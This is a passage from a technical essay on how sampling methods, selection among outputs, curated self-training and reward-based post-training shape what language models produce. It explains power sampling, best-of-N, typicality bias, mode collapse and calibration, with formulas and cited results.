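Since "a" is always followed by "b", these are also the probabilities of writing "ab". The most probable text therefore becomes steadily less likely as the temperature falls. At $T=0.25$, "ba" and "bb" are both more likely than "ab", with 36% each. Lowering the temperature can thus change how whole texts rank by probability, even though it can't change the ranking of next tokens.

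Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, give an exact formula for the difference. For two possible next tokens $a$ and $b$,

$$\frac{\text{odds of }a\text{ to }b\text{ under whole-text sharpening}}{\text{odds of }a\text{ to }b\text{ under token-level sharpening}}=e^{(\alpha-1)(H_b-H_a)}$$

where $H_a$ and $H_b$ measure how varied the continuations after each token are. The measure is the Rényi entropy, $H=\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\ln\sum_z q(z)^\alpha$, where $q(z)$ is the probability of continuation $z$. In the example, nothing is uncertain after "a", so $H_a=0$. After "b" there are two equally likely continuations, so $H_b=\ln 2$. The ratio at $\alpha=2$ is therefore 2, which matches the odds of 1.23 and 0.62 behind the percentages in the table.

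Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026) point out in *Reasoning with Sampling* that the gap between whole-text and token-level sharpening can be almost arbitrarily large, even for texts of two tokens. Suppose the first token "a" has a probability of 10% and one possible continuation, while "b" has a probability of 90% and 100,000 equally likely continuations. At $\alpha=2$, whole-text sharpening starts with "a" more than 99.9% of the time, and token-level sharpening does so about 1% of the time.

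This could matter for reasoning. An opening step may be likely because many different muddled solutions begin with it, even though each is improbable. A better opening may be less common but lead to one clear solution. Low temperature favours the more common opening, whereas the power distribution also depends on how probable the individual solutions following each opening are.

### Power sampling against reinforcement learning

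Nobody can compute the power distribution directly for long texts, because the sum in the formula covers every possible text. Karan and Du (2025), in a paper also called *Reasoning with Sampling*, approximate it by repeated revision. Their program picks a random position in a draft and has the model rewrite everything after it. It then computes the ratio of the new draft's probability to the old one's, with both raised to the power $\alpha$, and corrects for how likely the model is to propose each draft. The new draft replaces the old one with a probability that depends on this corrected ratio. The unknown sum is the same for both drafts, so it cancels.

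With enough revisions, the drafts would follow the power distribution. Karan and Du extended each text in blocks of 192 tokens and attempted ten revisions per block, with $\alpha=4$. They compared the results with those of the same models trained on mathematics problems using GRPO, a standard form of reinforcement learning. The table shows the share of problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved with one answer per problem.

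| Method | MATH500 (mathematics) | HumanEval (programming) | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| GRPO | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

Power sampling nearly matched reinforcement learning on mathematics and science and outperformed it on programming, without training or a program to check answers. But low temperature alone accounts for about three quarters of its gain on mathematics and programming. It also generated about 8.8 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling on the mathematics problems.

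The paper's largest reported lead over reinforcement learning, 59.8 percentage points on HumanEval, comes from a different model, Phi-3.5-mini-instruct. Power sampling scored 73.2% and GRPO 13.4%. But the model had scored 21.3% before GRPO training, so GRPO made it worse at programming. Phi-3.5-mini-instruct had also already been post-trained, which makes it a poor test of what a base model can do.

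Starting revisions at random positions is inefficient. A proof may depend on an early choice between induction and contradiction, but most random positions fall later, where revising changes only details. Zhou and colleagues start revisions more often where the entropy of the next token has just jumped, since a jump suggests that several continuations have become plausible. They report that this method outperformed both the earlier sampler and models trained with reinforcement learning across tests of mathematics, programming and science.

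### Where the improvement comes from

Power sampling uses no information except the model's own probabilities. Tomihari and Sato make this precise by showing that the power distribution is the solution to a reinforcement learning problem. Suppose training rewards a model for each text $x$ by $r(x)$ and penalises it for moving away from its original distribution $p$, with $\beta$ setting the strength of the penalty. The best possible distribution is then proportional to

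$$p(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

If the reward is the log of the text's probability, $r(x)=\ln p(x)$, this becomes $p(x)^{1+1/\beta}$, which is the power distribution with $\alpha=1+1/\beta$. Setting $\alpha=4$ is therefore equivalent to training the model with $\beta=1/3$ to write text to which it already assigns high probability.

Whether sharpening the distribution improves the answers depends on how closely the model's probabilities track what the user wants. Tomihari and Sato express this relationship as a covariance between the true reward and the log-probability, and their experiments on reasoning tasks support it. On mathematics problems that a model often gets right, likely solutions tend to be correct. But if a user asks for a persuasive letter and the most effective kind is rare, sharpening would make that kind even rarer.

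Even on reasoning tasks, sharpening can make a correct answer more likely and still lead to worse final results. *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (Yang, Sun and Ma, 2026) reports this effect when a program generates several solutions and takes a vote on the final answer. Suppose three different solutions reach the correct answer, each with a probability of 12%, and one wrong solution has a probability of 16%. The other 52% is spread over a great many unlikely solutions with various wrong answers. If we sharpen this distribution by raising each probability to the fourth power and rescaling, the unlikely solutions almost disappear. The correct answer's total probability rises from 36% to about 49%, but the wrong solution's rises from 16% to about 51%, so a vote over enough samples will usually pick the wrong answer.

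| | Correct answer | Strongest wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 36% | 16% |
| Power distribution, $\alpha=4$ | 49% | 51% |

Sharpening helps a user who samples one solution, because the chance of a correct answer rises from 36% to 49%. But in a vote among many solutions, the correct answer now narrowly loses, though it would have won before sharpening. It loses because sharpening favors the most probable individual texts, and the correct answer's probability was split among three texts.

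Yang and colleagues tested this with three models on three benchmarks. For each problem, the model wrote eight solutions by ordinary sampling. They compared giving each solution an equal vote with weighting the votes as the power distribution would, at $\alpha=4$. For programs, which have no short final answer to count, they chose the solution most representative of the group. The weighting lowered the score in seven of the nine model-benchmark pairs. The worst case was the 4-billion-parameter Nemotron model on olympiad mathematics, which fell from 34.1% to 15.7%, below the 21.5% it scored with one solution.

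This result is consistent with Karan and Du, who evaluated single answers. The weighted vote still beat a single ordinary sample in seven of the nine combinations, and both exceptions involved Nemotron. The vote also reused ordinary samples instead of drawing new ones from the power distribution. On a separate set of 1,118 questions, a similar shortcut gave the same final answer as repeated power sampling 99.6% of the time, but that check used only one model.

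The same exponent also has very different effects on different problems. At $\alpha=4$, the weight of each solution is proportional to the cube of its probability. If one solution's log-probability is 1 nat below another's, it gets about a twentieth of the other's weight, but at 10 nats below, it gets about a ten-trillionth, so a single solution effectively decides the vote. Yang and colleagues reduced this problem by weighting solutions according to their rank within each group of eight and limiting the advantage of the top-ranked ones. Compared with an equal vote, this raised the score in five combinations, left it unchanged in one and lowered it in three, by at most 1.0 percentage point.

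## How choosing among outputs changes what users see

Ordinary generation doesn't include a step that evaluates the finished text, but a person or a program can add one afterwards. Suppose 2% of a model's stories are excellent. Someone who generates 50 stories has a 64% chance of getting at least one excellent story, since $1-0.98^{50}\approx 0.64$. The model samples every story from the same distribution, and the goal of excellence is introduced when someone picks the best one. A reader who sees only that story may mistakenly think that the model set out to write something excellent.

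### Best-of-N

This procedure is called best-of-N. A program draws $N$ outputs for the same prompt, a person or a scoring program rates each one, and the user sees only the one with the highest rating. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the exact distribution of the result. If no two texts have the same rating, the probability of ending up with text $y$ is

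$$p_N(y)=F(y)^N-F^-(y)^N$$

where $F(y)$ is the chance that a single sample rates no higher than $y$, and $F^-(y)$ is the chance that it rates strictly lower. The first term is the probability that none of the $N$ samples beats $y$. The second removes the cases in which $y$ isn't among them.

Researchers often measure how far this moves the output from the original distribution with the formula $\ln N-\frac{N-1}{N}$, which gives about 1.84 nats for $N=16$. For comparison, a program that kept every output rated in the top 16% would also move the distribution by about 1.84 nats. Several papers had treated the formula as exact, but Beirami and colleagues proved that it is only an upper bound:

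$$\mathrm{KL}(p_N\,\|\,p)\le \ln N-\frac{N-1}{N}$$

Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. However many samples we draw, selection can at most produce the better output every time, so the divergence cannot exceed $\ln 2\approx 0.69$ nats, but the formula keeps growing with $N$. The formula is nearly exact for long texts, because each text is so improbable that the same one rarely appears twice among the samples.

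Unlike a change of temperature, selection can favour a text to which the model assigns a low probability, but only if that text appears among the samples. In the earlier example about persuasive letters, the predictor wrote the most effective kind about once in 30,000 attempts. Choosing the best of 16 letters would find one about 0.05% of the time, and an even chance of finding one would require roughly 21,000 letters.

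### An unreliable chooser

People don't always pick the better of two texts. A common model of their choices gives each text a rating $r(x)$ and assumes that a person shown $K$ texts picks text $x_k$ with probability

$$\frac{e^{r(x_k)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{r(x_j)}}$$

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, derive what happens as the number of texts on offer grows without limit. The distribution of chosen texts approaches

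$$p'(x)=\frac{p(x)\,e^{r(x)}}{\sum_y p(y)\,e^{r(y)}}$$

So selection multiplies each text's original probability by the exponential of its rating, then rescales the results to sum to 1. Reward training with a penalty for leaving the original distribution produces a distribution of the same form. This formula doesn't apply to a chooser who always takes the top-rated text, because with unlimited samples they would see only the highest-rated text the model can write.

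The difference is large. Suppose again that 2% of the stories are excellent, and compare a perfect judge with a reader who picks an excellent story over an ordinary one nine times in ten ($e^r=9$ for excellent stories and 1 for the rest).

| Stories to choose from | Perfect judge picks an excellent one | Unreliable reader picks an excellent one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 2 | 4.0% | 3.6% |
| 10 | 18.3% | 9.5% |
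| 50 | 63.6% | 13.8% |
| No limit | 100% | 15.5% |

The unreliable reader gains little after the first few dozen stories, because a larger pool contains more ordinary stories as well as more excellent ones, and each ordinary story has a small chance of being picked. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for high-rated texts, the gap between a pool of $K$ texts and the limit of an infinitely large pool shrinks at least as fast as $\sqrt{\ln K/K}$, up to a constant.

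### When varied samples help

Raising the temperature makes more sense for a user who intends to choose among several outputs. Suppose a higher setting doubles the share of excellent stories from 2% to 4% but turns 30% of the output into nonsense. A user who takes the first story will probably regret the change. But if a perfect judge picks the best of 50 stories, the chance of getting an excellent one rises from 64% to 87%, and the nonsense only wastes time.

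The benefit of choosing among outputs depends heavily on the judge. At the original temperature, a scoring program might rate every excellent story as excellent but also give that rating to one in fifty ordinary stories. Because ordinary stories are so common, about half of the stories it rated excellent would be ordinary. The story it chose from 50 would then be excellent 44% of the time instead of 64%, and taking more samples could not raise that figure above 51%. Using the unreliable scores from Anthropic's 2024 models to choose persuasive arguments would presumably have helped little.

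Different selection rules can also lead users to see different replies from the same model. In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues, 2025), nine open-weight models imitated people's replies on X, Bluesky and Reddit. Each model wrote 20 candidates per message. One rule selected the candidate closest in meaning to the person's real reply, and the other selected the one that a classifier rated most likely to be human. The two rules selected the same candidate only about 5–10% of the time, compared with 5% expected by chance.

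| Median similarity to the real reply | Bluesky | X | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt with a persona, no selection | 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Best prompt, selected for meaning | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Best prompt, selected for human style | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.19 |

Selecting for style typically made the replies 5–10 percentage points harder for a separate detector to identify, but moved them further from what the person had said. An ordinary user can't apply the first rule, because it needs the real reply, but it shows that the models had often written something closer to that reply than a single sample would suggest. Selecting for style did little for one model, Qwen 2.5 7B, and Pagan and colleagues suggest that its 20 candidates were too alike to leave much choice.

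### Raters who prefer familiar text

A judge can be consistent and still have a taste that works against the user. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that human raters have a typicality bias, meaning that they prefer more familiar text when quality is equal. They express a rating as

$$r(y)=r_{\text{true}}(y)+\alpha\ln p(y)$$

where $p$ is a base model's probability for the text. A positive $\alpha$ means that raters reward text for being predictable.

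To test this, they used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people had rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They found 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and checked whether people rated the more predictable answer as more helpful. The estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 using probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 using those from GLM 4.5, both base models, with a standard error of about 0.07. An answer one standard deviation less predictable than the other in its pair had about a 41% chance of being rated more helpful, compared with about 59% for an answer one standard deviation more predictable, a difference of 17 to 19 percentage points depending on the model.

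However, a clear, well-organised answer may be both more predictable and more helpful than an equally correct but muddled one, so part of the effect could be good judgement. In four other preference datasets that Zhang and colleagues examined, the preferred answer was the more predictable one 54–62% of the time. That evidence is weaker because they couldn't match the answers on correctness, and because GPT-4, not people, labelled one of the datasets.

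In the exponential formula, if $r$ contains the term $\alpha\ln p(y)$, multiplying by $e^{r}$ turns $p(y)$ into $p(y)^{1+\alpha}$. Among equally good texts, a biased rater therefore makes likely texts more likely, as the power distribution does. The measured 0.57 applies to the average log-probability per token, whereas $\alpha$ applies to the log-probability of the whole text. For an answer of 100 tokens, the equivalent $\alpha$ is 0.0057, which would barely change the result of a single round of selection, but repeated selection or reward training can amplify the effect.

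The overall output doesn't necessarily become less varied either. Skobelev and colleagues found that fine-tuned models can produce more varied text than the texts they are meant to match, depending on the model and the dataset. But they agree that a perfect estimate of the raters' preferences would still contain a typicality bias, and that collecting more ratings wouldn't remove it.

### Asking for several answers with probabilities

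Verbalized sampling, the method in the paper's title, uses a prompt to try to get around this. The prompt is an instruction to give five possible responses to the user's request, each with a numerical probability, and to sample at random either from the full distribution or from its tails, where each response should have a probability below 0.10. The user then writes an ordinary request, such as one for a short story about a bear. The model writes the probabilities as text in its reply, and the sampling program doesn't compute them.

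The reasoning is that the most typical reply to "tell me a joke about coffee" is the most typical joke, while the most typical reply to a request for a distribution of jokes is a varied list. Zhang and colleagues prove that even a model that always gives its single most likely reply could describe the base model's whole distribution in that reply, but not that it would. In one encouraging test, they asked Claude 4 Sonnet for US states with probabilities and averaged the probabilities over ten replies. The averages were close to how often the states appear in a large collection of web text (a divergence of 0.12).

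Across poems, stories and jokes, the method produced outputs that were 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as those from direct requests, by an automatic measure. People also rated pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| Task | One answer per request | Five answers, no probabilities | Five answers with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
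| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all of the gain came from asking for a list, and the probabilities mattered more for poems and stories. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the original verbalized sampling prompt with a plain request to generate all the answers, using simple questions with many right answers. With up to 100 answers from GPT-4o, the plain request reached 92.8% coverage and verbalized sampling 77.6%. With Llama 8B, the figures were 92.4% and 89.3%. Asking for a list may be enough for such questions, since a list already discourages repetition.

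Verbalized sampling also gives the user five answers instead of one, so someone still has to choose among them. Producing five answers takes longer than producing one, and Zhang and colleagues report that less capable models sometimes write worse when they produce the whole set.

### Judging a model from a few outputs

Most people see one reply at a time. In *Beyond One Output* (Reif, Yang and colleagues, 2026), 13 researchers who work with language models described how misleading this can be. One pointed out that a single output from model A could equally have come from model B. Another had recruited her husband and a graduate student to run prompts by hand hundreds of times, looking for rare behaviour. The paper cites a study by Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues in which people writing prompts stopped as soon as the behaviour they wanted appeared once, or gave up on a promising prompt after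 one failure. Other work it cites found that showing people a single response encourages them to trust the model too much and to see it as humanlike, while showing them several helps them understand that the model is probabilistic.

The interviewed researchers often sampled five to ten outputs to get a feel for a prompt. A sample that small can reveal a recurring pattern, but it cannot rule out a fault, because a prompt that fails 26% of the time will still produce ten good outputs in a row about one time in twenty.

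Some patterns in a model's outputs are visible only when a user sees many of them. A model asked for a made-up historical figure may call her Elara, and a user who sees only that output can't tell that most of the others use the same name. When Reif and colleagues asked a model for a Greek god or goddess at temperatures from 0.1 to 0.9, it named Zeus every time and varied only the phrasing. They built a tool that merges many outputs into one branching diagram, then asked people to judge which of two sets of outputs was more varied. Accuracy was 12 percentage points higher with the diagram than with a plain list. For questions about details, accuracy was higher with the list, by 6 points for one set of outputs and 10 points when comparing two.

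A published example has usually been selected in this way, and readers seldom know how many outputs the author discarded. The example shows that the model can produce the text with that prompt and those settings, but it is weak evidence of how often the model does so. Suppose one model writes excellent stories 2% of the time and another 20% of the time. One excellent story, published without selection, favours the second model by 10 to 1. If the author picked the best of 50, the first model would produce an excellent story 64% of the time and the second nearly 100%, so the same story favours the second by only about 1.6 to 1.

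Selection can happen without anyone intending it. If 10,000 people each try a prompt once and only the most surprised one posts the result, readers see something like the best of 10,000. Embarrassing failures spread the same way, and we can't tell how common the problem was from a hand-picked example such as GPT-3's reply about the frog.

### Training on chosen outputs

Outputs that users choose can also become training data. The image generator Midjourney shows a user four pictures, and the user picks one to enlarge. The public dataset JourneyDB collects the enlarged pictures, so a model trained on it learns from what people selected. The same can happen to text that people generate, choose and post online.

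Ferbach and colleagues studied a model that trains only on its own chosen outputs, round after round. In the large-pool limit, each round multiplies every text's probability by $e^{r(x)}$, so after $t$ rounds

$$p_t(x)\propto p_0(x)\,e^{t\,r(x)}$$

With the unreliable reader from the earlier example, each round multiplies the odds of an excellent story by nine, so the share of excellent stories rises from 2% to 16%, 62% and then 94% over three rounds. Similarly, retraining on wins in the card game kept doubling the odds of a good first move. Ordinary next-token training on the chosen texts can therefore move a model toward a goal that isn't in the loss, because the texts were chosen to serve that goal.

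They proved that, for any pool of two or more, the process ends with only the highest-rated outputs that the original model could produce. If several outputs tie for the highest rating, they keep their original proportions, so variety can survive among texts that people like exactly equally. But even a slight typicality bias would break the tie and eventually eliminate the less familiar style. If people prefer a familiar style to an equally good unfamiliar one 52.5% of the time, the familiar style's odds grow by about 10% per round, or 148-fold over 50 rounds.

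*Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (Zhao, Fu and Pham, 2025) extends the theory to raters who disagree and make mistakes. Training only on chosen outputs still converges, but small changes in the ratings can lead to a very different result. Mixing in text from a fixed reference source in every round makes the result stable. The proof requires the reference share to exceed $1-1/K$ when people choose among $K$ candidates, which is 75% for four candidates.

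These proofs assume that people's tastes stay fixed. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) let tastes drift towards whatever the model produces, and prove that an output with a large enough early advantage will take over completely. In their main experiment, about 10% of an image model's pictures showed aeroplanes at the start. After 20 rounds of training with simulated users who initially preferred aeroplanes, more than 95% did. When the users initially preferred cats, the model moved towards cats instead. When real photographs made up 90% of each round's training data, all ten kinds of picture stayed close to equally common in both cases.

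The experiment suggests that a model needs less real data than the proof's guarantee requires. The proof guarantees a single stable outcome only when the share of generated data is below a threshold. With this experiment's settings, that threshold is about one part in ten billion, but the experiment used 10%. Wei and colleagues say their constants describe the worst case, so the theorem explains why real data can help but not how much is needed.

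Differences between people might also preserve variety. Falahati and colleagues analyse two groups with different favourites, where the first group makes a fraction $q$ of the choices. Under certain assumptions, chiefly that each group cares little for the other's favourites, the model eventually devotes about a fraction $q$ of its output to the first group's favourites and the rest to the second's. Their image experiment supports this when the groups have equal influence. The entropy over ten kinds of picture, which can be at most 2.30, was 1.10 with two equal groups and 0.03 with one group. But when one of the two groups made only 30% of the choices, its favourites almost vanished, and entropy was 0.04 rather than the 0.61 that a 30/70 division would give.

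*When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) proves that when models train on one another's outputs, adding more human-chosen data to one model's training can, under some conditions, leave that model less aligned with its users in the long run.

The proofs generally assume a model that fits its training data perfectly. The experiments used toy data, small pictures and, for text, GPT-2, which is an old and small model. In one of the GPT-2 tests, the simulated users judged text only by its word count. This makes the outcome easy to check, but it is very different from people choosing stories they like.

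## What post-training changes in the conflict

Most people who ask a language model for a proof or a story use an assistant, which its developers have trained to do more than predict. Training with rewards can remove much of the conflict between prediction and the prompt, because a reward can depend on whether a proof is valid or whether readers like a story, which log loss can't. But some conflict can remain, because reward training starts from a predictor and often penalises moving far from it, and the reward may not measure what the user wants.

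### Reward minus divergence

After the demonstration stage, reward training changes the objective. The model writes a response $y$ to a prompt $x$, a scoring program or an automatic check gives it a reward $r(x,y)$, and training adjusts the model to increase

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid x)\bigr)$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the model it started from, often one already trained on demonstrations. The divergence is the average of $\ln(\pi/\pi_{\text{base}})$ over responses from $\pi$, so it grows as $\pi$ becomes more likely to produce text that $\pi_{\text{base}}$ rarely produced. As before, $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

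The best possible result is the exponential formula that Tomihari and Sato used to explain power sampling, and *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes a short derivation of it. For a fixed prompt, one differentiates the objective with respect to the probability of each response, using a multiplier $\lambda$ to keep the probabilities adding up to 1:

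$$r(y)-\beta\left(\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y)}+1\right)+\lambda=0$$

Solving for $\pi$ gives

$$\pi(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Suppose a good response has a base probability of 10% and earns a reward of 1, while everything else earns 0.

| $\beta$ | Factor applied to the good response | Its new probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 23% |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 45% |
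| 0.25 | 55 | 86% |
| 0.1 | 22,000 | 99.96% |

The base probability remains a factor at every $\beta$, so two responses with the same reward keep their original ratio. If the good response has two equally good versions, a conventional one with a base probability of 9% and an unusual one with 1%, they end up with 77% and 9% at $\beta=0.25$. The bad responses have mostly gone, but the user still sees the conventional version nine times as often as the unusual one. The bad responses also keep their relative proportions, so the model's most common failures are the same as the base model's.

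A very rare response needs a very large reward to become likely. At $\beta=0.25$, a response that starts with a probability of one in a million would need a reward about 3.5 points higher than the rest to reach a probability of one half.

Reward training does help with the lottery problem, in which most of the agents who got rich had bought tickets. When outcomes depend on luck, reward training favors the action with the highest average reward over many attempts. That average is 1 for careful investment and 0.045 for tickets. A model that imitated the successful agents would invest carefully 10% of the time. Under the formula, this rises to 19% at $\beta=0.25$ and 99% at $\beta=0.1$. With a weak enough penalty, the model chooses the action that works best, even if few people took it.

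### Pressure towards a few responses

If every reward is either 1 or 0, as $\beta$ shrinks the formula approaches the base distribution restricted to the rewarded responses, which would preserve all the variety among good answers. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains why real training may produce a different distribution. A network generally can't represent the restricted distribution exactly, so training optimizes for the best distribution the network can represent, and an easy option is to write the same valid answer every time.

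For example, suppose a varied model gives valid answers 95% of the time and has a divergence of 2.5 nats from the base model. A repetitive model always gives the same valid answer and has a divergence of 10 nats. Their scores are $0.95-2.5\beta$ and $1-10\beta$, so the repetitive model scores higher when $\beta$ is below about 0.007. Below that value, a gain of five percentage points in validity outweighs the loss of variety.

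*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure to the goal of maximising average reward, which the divergence penalty only counteracts. A model that always writes the same top-rated response gets the same average reward as one that alternates among a hundred top-rated responses. The paper proposes dividing each reward by the probability of the outcome, so that common successes count for less.

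A strong penalty can preserve variety but limit how many problems a model learns to solve. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) trained a small Qwen model with six penalty strengths. On the PantryPlan task, the strongest penalty ($\beta=0.3$) kept diversity at 0.93, close to the initial 0.91, and the model solved 83% of problems within eight attempts. On the MathIR task, the model solved only 21% with the same penalty. A different method, which rehearses correct solutions found earlier in training, reached 82% on MathIR, though with less variety.

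### Where the variety disappears

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed the open model Olmo 3 through each stage of three training programmes. They drew 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table gives the average change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

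| Programme | Demonstrations | Preference pairs | Checkable rewards | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero (rewards only) | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The largest loss of diversity came from training on demonstrations, when the model was still learning by next-token prediction. The Think demonstrations were about 2.3 million reasoning examples written by two other models, and a model that accurately predicts text from only two sources will have a narrow range. Instruct started from the collapsed Think model, trained on text from more sources, and regained a median of 40% of the lost diversity. Karouzos and colleagues acknowledge that some of that recovery may come from the retraining itself rather than the added sources.

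The formula for reward training therefore can't explain most of this loss. Olmo 3's reward stage had no divergence penalty, yet it changed average diversity very little. The effect was large on some tasks, though. On school mathematics problems, Instruct's diversity fell in this stage by 37% of the base model's level, probably because one solution method came to dominate.

Some of the lost diversity was among wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues measured only correct answers, 83% of the drop remained on a test of following precise formatting instructions, but only 38% remained on a programming test. In creative writing, an AI judge preferred the final Think and Instruct models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time, although their diversity had fallen by 63%. RL-Zero kept nearly all its diversity, but the judge preferred its stories only about half the time.

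A user might not notice the collapse in diversity from the wording, because on the story prompts Think's score for varied vocabulary rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while its diversity of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Suppressing the written reasoning generally didn't restore the diversity, and it made answers to hard problems much less accurate.

If narrow demonstrations reduce variety, demonstrations from a broad population should restore it. Skobelev and colleagues tested this with four small post-trained models. They measured how similar two answers to the same question tend to be, then divided the model's similarity by the human similarity, so a ratio above 1 means that the model's answers vary less than people's. On three large opinion surveys, three of the four models started with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. After fine-tuning on enough real survey answers, all four came close to 1.

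On programming problems, the ratios started between 0.74 and 1.64. Some models were therefore more varied than human programmers, and fine-tuning moved the ratios towards 1 from both directions. Skobelev and colleagues also prove a limit on the gap. If $C(p)$ and $C(q)$ are the similarity of two random human answers and of two random model answers, then

$$|C(p)-C(q)|\le\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}$$

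The right-hand side is the square root of the model's excess log loss. An excess of 0.01 nats per answer allows a gap of at most 0.1, so a model that predicts survey answers almost perfectly must be about as varied as the respondents. For an essay, the total excess can easily be more than 1 nat, in which case the bound allows any gap.

### Predicting other people's text

Reward training can also make a model worse at next-token prediction. An early study, *Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024), compared the base models Llama 2 and OLMo with versions trained on human preferences. The preference-trained versions were worse at predicting web pages, scientific papers, news, and even conversations like those used to train assistants. They remained worse after further next-token training on the same kind of text.

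These models were very good at predicting their own text. While continuing it, they gave the most likely token an average probability of nearly 90%, compared with less than 70% for the base models. Among 100 answers to the same prompt, the most common sequence of ten words or tokens appeared in an average of 60. Longer shared passages, which the researchers call anchor spans, came in the same order across answers.

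Li and colleagues suggest that this may be a consequence of acting towards a goal. A writer with a plan needs to know roughly what comes later, so its own text has to be predictable to it, whereas a predictor of arbitrary documents has to stay uncertain wherever human writers vary. The argument is plausible, but they tested models from 2023 and early 2024, and their experiments don't establish that the trade-off is unavoidable.

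Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) report a similar result from a much larger test in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*. They collected transcripts of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and measured how well models predicted each response. Post-trained models did worse than their base versions in almost every comparison. The gap was small, averaging 0.11 standard deviations for instruction-tuned models and 0.14 for reasoning models. But among instruction-tuned Qwen models it grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, while the base models kept improving.

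Binz and colleagues found that the models' top guesses became less accurate after post-training. Greater certainty alone should not have changed that accuracy, so overconfidence isn't the only cause. However, a model called Centaur, which was trained further on human responses, improved by 0.28 standard deviations on experiments it had not seen. As with Skobelev's surveys, the result depended on what the model was further trained to match.

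Post-trained models may still have knowledge that they fail to use. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) tested what models know about real-world statistics, and post-trained versions did as well as their base models or better, although all of them did poorly. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) instructed GPT-4o to answer A with 70% probability and B with 30%. It answered A in all 200 separate calls, but when they asked it to describe the distribution in a single reply, it correctly gave 70% and 30%.

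Raising the temperature wouldn't fix this. On some of Jang and colleagues' tests, the gap between the two highest logits was above 14, so recovering a 70/30 split would take a temperature of about 17, and OpenAI allowed at most 2. They also followed OLMo-2 through its training. Its average total variation distance from the requested distributions rose from 0.24 for the base model to 0.32 after training on demonstrations, 0.41 after preference training and 0.44 after training with checkable rewards.

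More training doesn't always have this effect. A version of Qwen2.5 given further next-token training, largely on code, scored 0.17, slightly better than the base model's 0.20. The instruction-tuned version scored 0.54. The base models weren't reliable samplers either, and results in *UnpredictaBench* (2026) were more mixed. Instruction tuning usually reduced variety there, but it slightly improved one measure of how well samples fitted a requested distribution, partly because base models sometimes produced impossible values.

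### Confidence and correctness

A model is calibrated if its answers are right 70% of the time when it gives them 70% probability. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) explains that next-token prediction encourages calibration, because correcting any systematic overconfidence lowers the log loss.

A reward for correct answers removes that incentive. Suppose answer A is right 70% of the time and B 30%, and a calibrated base model gives them those probabilities. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and $\beta=0.25$, the formula raises the probability of A to 92%. Sampled answers are now right 67% of the time instead of 58%, so users benefit. But A is still right only 70% of the time, so the model's probabilities now understate the uncertainty.

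*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) measured the change in calibration error on multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. Calibration error is the average gap between the probabilities a model assigns to its answers and how often those answers are right.

| Model | Accuracy, base → assistant | Error, base | Error, post-trained | Error, post-trained in chat format |
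|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% → 69% | 7% | 12% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74% → 79% | 6% | 8% | 11% |
| Qwen3 4B | 68% → 73% | 4% | 24% | 24% |
| Qwen3 30B | 81% → 83% | 4% | 11% | 14% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49% → 58% | 6% | 38% | 42% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73% → 74% | 10% | 22% | 25% |

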